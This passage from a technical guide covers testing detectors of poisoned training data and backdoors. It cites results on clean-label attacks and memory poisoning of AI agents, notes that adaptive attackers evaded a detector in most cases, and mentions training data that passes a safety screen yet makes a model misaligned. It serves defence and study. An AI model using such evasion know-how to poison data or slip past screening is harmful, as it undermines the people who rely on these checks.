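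A harder case is Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that makes small changes to training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen image, which is itself unaltered. Esfandiari and colleagues trained 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models on CIFAR-10, with 1.1% of the training data poisoned. The attack succeeded in 35% of cases. With ε = 0.15, the test missed 9% and gave 3% false alarms. If the 9% refers to the successful attacks, the test missed about three of 35, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 23%. The result is still encouraging, because inspecting the chosen image would reveal nothing wrong.

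This test is applied to inputs to the model and doesn't identify the poisoned training samples. To detect a backdoor, the defender needs inputs that carry the trigger, which may not arrive until the model is in use. A targeted attack can be detected only by testing the exact image the attacker chose.

The most demanding requirement is a clean training set. A defender who can train a good model on trusted data may not need the suspect data. The test makes more sense when someone has checked one version of a dataset and wants to use a newer one that an attacker may have altered. Esfandiari and colleagues don't know how much clean data the method needs. Their formal definition covers attacks that alter existing samples, not ones that add new samples. They also leave open whether a poisoned sample could have exactly the same distribution as a clean one.

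## Testing the detector before relying on it

No detector catches every change to a dataset, so a defender has to test which changes theirs catches on their own data. Published results are a poor substitute. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Researchers had tested over 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10 but only about a fifth on ImageNet, and very few of the defences screen data before training. Abad and colleagues also ran about 15 defences against five attacks. None of these defences uses transport distances, but a transport detector could have most of the problems they found.

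A defender can test a detector in six steps:

1. Run it on data known to be clean and count the false alarms.
2. Plant known poison of several types and in several amounts.
3. Swap the reference set for another one.
4. Add clean data that differ from the reference for honest reasons.
5. Remove the flagged samples, retrain and check whether the attack still works.
6. Run a detector built on a different principle on the same data.

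Training the models takes most of the time, while transport scores are quick enough to compute many times. The defender should still time the detector on a dataset as large as the real one, because several defences in the review's experiments did not finish within ten hours.

The defender should choose the features, the cost weights and the cut-off before measuring anything. If they adjust the cut-off until it catches the planted poison, the resulting recall applies only to that poison. It also helps to hold back one or two types of attack for a final run.

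### False alarms on clean data

The easiest test is to split the trusted samples at random, treat one part as the training set and use the other as the reference. A permutation test should then raise false alarms at about the rate the defender chose, so a 5% rate should give about ten alarms in 200 random splits. Twenty or more would point to a mistake, such as training the encoder on only one of the two parts.

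Passing this test shows little more than that the code works, because both parts come from the same source. A harder test uses batches of checked data collected separately, but in the same way as the data the defender will screen. If half of these batches set off the alarm, the detector is responding to ordinary differences between batches, and an alarm on the screened data would be very weak evidence of poisoning.

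For single-sample scores, the defender counts the clean samples that score above the cut-off, both overall and for each class and contributor. An acceptable overall rate can hide a much higher rate in one class, as it did for SCR.

The defender then trains one model on the samples that remain and another on the full clean dataset. If their accuracy differs greatly, the detector has failed the test, even if its false-alarm rate looks tolerable. Most papers in the review do not discuss what the defence does when there is no attack. When Abad and colleagues ran their defences on unpoisoned CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, average accuracy ranged from 4% to 82% depending on the defence. With Meta-Sift, the method for selecting clean samples, accuracy was 13%. On ImageNet, however, Meta-Sift was the only method that kept accuracy high (66% to 80%) and brought the attack success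 rate close to zero. Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings, which may explain some of the losses. Even so, someone who had seen only the ImageNet results would not have expected such low accuracy on CIFAR-100.

### Planting known poison

To measure recall, the defender needs to know which samples are poisoned. They can apply published attacks to clean samples, mix the results into a dataset and keep a list of what they planted. If they plant poison in the suspect dataset, they have to delete it afterwards and recompute the scores, because the planted samples affect the other samples' scores.

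A reasonable set of test attacks includes flipped labels, a dirty-label patch, a trigger blended over the whole image, a clean-label backdoor and feature collision. The five attacks that appear most often in the review date from 2021 or earlier, and researchers have largely overlooked clean-label attacks. If a transport detector has been tested only on dirty-label attacks, its good results may come from the label term in the ground cost.

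Only 9 of the 183 papers report how stealthy their attacks were. Abad and colleagues recommend choosing attacks that are stealthy in different ways. The WaNet attack, which warps images slightly, is hard to notice in the pixels but not in a network's features, while the reverse is true of the Adap-Blend attack. A detector that measures distances between features may do well against WaNet and badly against Adap-Blend, so the defender should plant both.

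The test should also include simple attacks. BadNets is the oldest and crudest attack in the comparison, but it still succeeded 93.8% of the time on CIFAR-100 against incompatibility clustering, a defense that splits the training data into groups and looks for the poisoned ones.

Before treating a miss as a failure of the detector, the defender should train a model on the planted data and check that the attack works. On MNIST, two of the five attacks had little effect on the model, so missing them was not a serious flaw in a detector.

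Abad and colleagues used poison fractions of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The defender should also test smaller fractions, down to the smallest at which the attack still works. For clean-label attacks, the poisoned fraction of the target class matters more than the poisoned fraction of the dataset. Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, which is 1% of the training set, so a clean-label attack that poisons 1% of the dataset has to alter every image in the target class. A dirty-label attack of the same size adds 500 poisoned images to the class's 500 genuine ones.

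The detector fails this step if its recall is close to the share of data it removes. Suppose it removes 10% of the dataset and catches 95% of the patches but only 12% of the clean-label poison. It is then hardly better against clean-label attacks than deleting samples at random.

A single run gives only a rough estimate. If the detector finds 40 of 50 planted samples, the true recall could be from about 66% to 90%. Planting more samples would narrow this range but would also raise the poison fraction and make detection easier. Repeating the test with different samples and triggers at the same fraction is better. Abad and colleagues repeated a BadNets test ten times with 0.5% poison. Accuracy on clean images was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them.

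### Changing the reference and adding honest shift

The defender next replaces the reference with another trusted set of the same size and scores the dataset again. If the detector flags 10% of the samples each time, two unrelated rankings would share about 10% of their flagged samples. An overlap of 30% would be a failure, because most of the flagged samples would then depend on the choice of reference. Some disagreement about clean samples does little harm, so recall on the planted poison is a better measure than overlap. If recall falls from 80% to 50% when only the reference changes, the defender can't rely on either figure.

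In *LAVA*, changing the reference also changes the encoder. To find which one caused a difference in results, the defender can first change the reference while keeping the old encoder, then retrain the encoder. Running the detector with half the reference samples shows whether collecting more would help. The defender can also test moving one or two planted samples into the reference, because even one can ruin some detectors.

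The next test adds clean data that differ from the reference for reasons other than poisoning, such as a new camera or a change in class proportions. A whole-dataset alarm fails the test if these data set it off. In the earlier example of the class-wise cost, a surplus of only about half a percentage point in one class would add as much to the distance as mislabelling 1% of the images. Without a correction for class proportions, the alarm can't distinguish the two.

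If the detector ranks samples, the defender should add unusual clean samples and planted poison together and check which it ranks as more suspicious. Suppose a cut-off catches 80% of the poison and flags 5% of ordinary clean images, but 60% of clean images from a new camera. If that camera supplies a tenth of the clean data, the overall share of clean images flagged rises from 5% to 10.5%. Removing the flagged images also takes away most of the model's examples from that camera, which it may need.

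### Retraining after removal

A detector with high recall can still miss enough poison to produce a backdoor. The defender therefore removes the flagged samples, trains a new model from scratch and measures the attack success rate with the planted trigger. For comparison, they need a model trained on all the data and another trained after removing the same number of samples at random. The detector has failed if the attack works about as well on the new model as on the one trained after random removal.

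Training models with progressively less poison shows how much recall the defender needs. Suppose a backdoor works with 100 poisoned samples but not with 50, and the test plants 500. The detector then has to catch at least 90% of those 500. At 80% recall, 100 poisoned samples would remain, which is enough for the backdoor to work.

Abad and colleagues found that methods that filter outliers often preserved accuracy but left the backdoor active. The table gives their average results on CIFAR-100 for three methods that screen training data.

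| Method | Accuracy, no poison | Accuracy, 5% poison | Attack success, 0.5% poison | Attack success, 5% poison | Attack success, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 69% | 55% | 41% | 80% | 95% |
| Incompatibility clustering | 69% | 67% | 56% | 80% | 95% |
| Meta-Sift | 13% | 12% | 8% | 48% | 68% |

Meta-Sift has the lowest attack success rate in the table, at 8%, but its model classified only about one clean image in eight correctly. A model that has learned so little may not have learned the backdoor either, so the defender should read the attack success rate together with accuracy.

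Some attackers have aims that neither figure measures. *Exploiting the Data Gap* (Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who can only hide values in a data table. The attacker wants an analyst who fills the gaps and fits a regression model to conclude that an important variable has no effect. In a small illustration, hiding one coordinate in 8.4% of the samples made the variable look irrelevant, while the model's accuracy fell only from 83.6% to 83.1%.

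Koyuncu and colleagues also tested *LAVA* as a defence, using data on wine quality. The attacker targeted alcohol content, which is highly significant in the complete data, and hid fewer than a fifth of its values. The analyst replaced each missing value with the average of the others. The researchers then ranked the samples with *LAVA* and discarded those with the lowest *LAVA* values. After they had discarded half of the imputed data, the p-value for alcohol still averaged close to 0.1 over 20 trials. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the analyst would still have wrongly concluded that alcohol was not significant. Hiding the same share of values at random did not make alcohol look irrelevant.

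*LAVA* may have done badly because the hidden values were filled in with the average. A sample with an average alcohol content usually lies close to the clean data, even if its real alcohol content was unusual. The attack works by choosing which values to hide, and the completed samples show little trace of that choice.

The p-value is an imperfect measure here because discarding data tends to raise it, with or without an attack. Comparing the estimated coefficients with the true ones avoids this problem. Koyuncu and colleagues write that, despite the defence, the estimates were 6 to 7 times closer to the attacker's target than to the truth. However, the caption of the plot they refer to describes another test, which used a nearest-neighbour method on Californian house prices, so that ratio may not apply to *LAVA*. In the house-price test, the defence restored the right conclusion once it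 had discarded 30% of the data. The two tests used different data and kinds of regression, so they don't show which method is better.

### Comparing with a different kind of detector

A second detector is most useful if it fails for different reasons than the first. An MMD score computed on the same features is too similar to the optimal transport distance, because neither can detect poison that the encoder ignores. PSBD and SCR are better choices because they test for the effects of a backdoor in a model trained on the suspect data.

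The defender runs both detectors on the same planted poison and counts the samples that both miss. If each catches 60% and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. If they miss the same samples, the total stays at 60% and the second detector adds only false alarms. Two detectors together can flag twice as many samples as one, so the fair comparison is between the pair and the transport detector alone, with its cut-off set to flag the same number of samples as the pair. Abad and colleagues also advise putting the same effort into tuning each method, since a carefully tuned detector will often beat one left on its default settings.

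A second detector that works well on simple attacks may also fail on others. In *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (2021), Doan, Lao and Li measured how closely activation clustering matched the true split into clean and poisoned images, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The score was at least 0.979 for a plain patch attack but at most 0.101 for their Wasserstein Backdoor. However, their attacker controlled the model's training, which someone who only contributes data can't do, and they did not test a transport detector.

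### How far a cut-off carries over to a new attack

Planted poison tests the detector only against attacks that the defender thought of. About 58% of the defences in the review come with a test or discussion of an attacker who adapts to them. Poison that resembles clean data is an acknowledged weakness of *LAVA*. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* that backdoors closer to the model's ordinary task are harder to detect. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. One precaution is to have a colleague who knows the detector prepare some of the planted poison, and to report the recall on those samples separately.

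Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, proves a limit on how much recall can change between a known attack and a new one. The paper concerns poisoned entries in the memory of AI agents, and its detector doesn't use optimal transport, but the proof needs only the distributions of the scores. Let ε be the W1 distance between the scores of the planted poison and those of the new poison. Let g be a ceiling on the density of both sets of scores. With g = 2, for instance, no interval of length 0.1 can contain more than 20% of the scores. If the cut-off stays the same, recall changes by at most

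√(2 · g · ε),

plus a sampling error that shrinks as the defender uses more clean samples to set the cut-off. With g = 2 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.2, or 20 percentage points. A detector that caught 90% of the planted poison might therefore catch only 70% of the new poison, although the scores have moved very little on average.

We can get a tighter limit because, for single numbers such as scores, W1 is the area between the two cumulative curves. If recall changes by D, the curves are D apart at the cut-off. The gap between them can't shrink faster than g per unit of score, so it takes a distance of at least D/g on each side of the cut-off to close. The area is therefore at least that of a triangle with height D and base 2D/g, which is D²/g. So D is at most √(g · ε), or about 14 points in the example.

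A 14-point loss is a worst case. If every score drops by 0.01, recall falls by at most 2 points. Recall falls by 14 points only if the whole change affects samples just above the cut-off, with 14% of the poisoned samples each scoring 0.07 lower. A defender can check how exposed they are by counting the planted samples that score only slightly above the cut-off.

The defender can't measure ε for an attack they have never seen, but they can compare the scores of the attacks they planted. If the clean-label scores are 0.5 away from the patch scores and g is 2, both limits allow recall to change by 100 points or more, so recall on patches gives no assurance about clean-label poison. An attacker who knows the detector may also be able to make ε large. In Gowda's tests, such an attacker evaded detection in 80% to 100% of cases without making the attack less effective.

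Transport scores also depend on the rest of the dataset, so the same attack can score differently in another dataset. The defender should therefore repeat the tests whenever the encoder, the reference or the data source changes.
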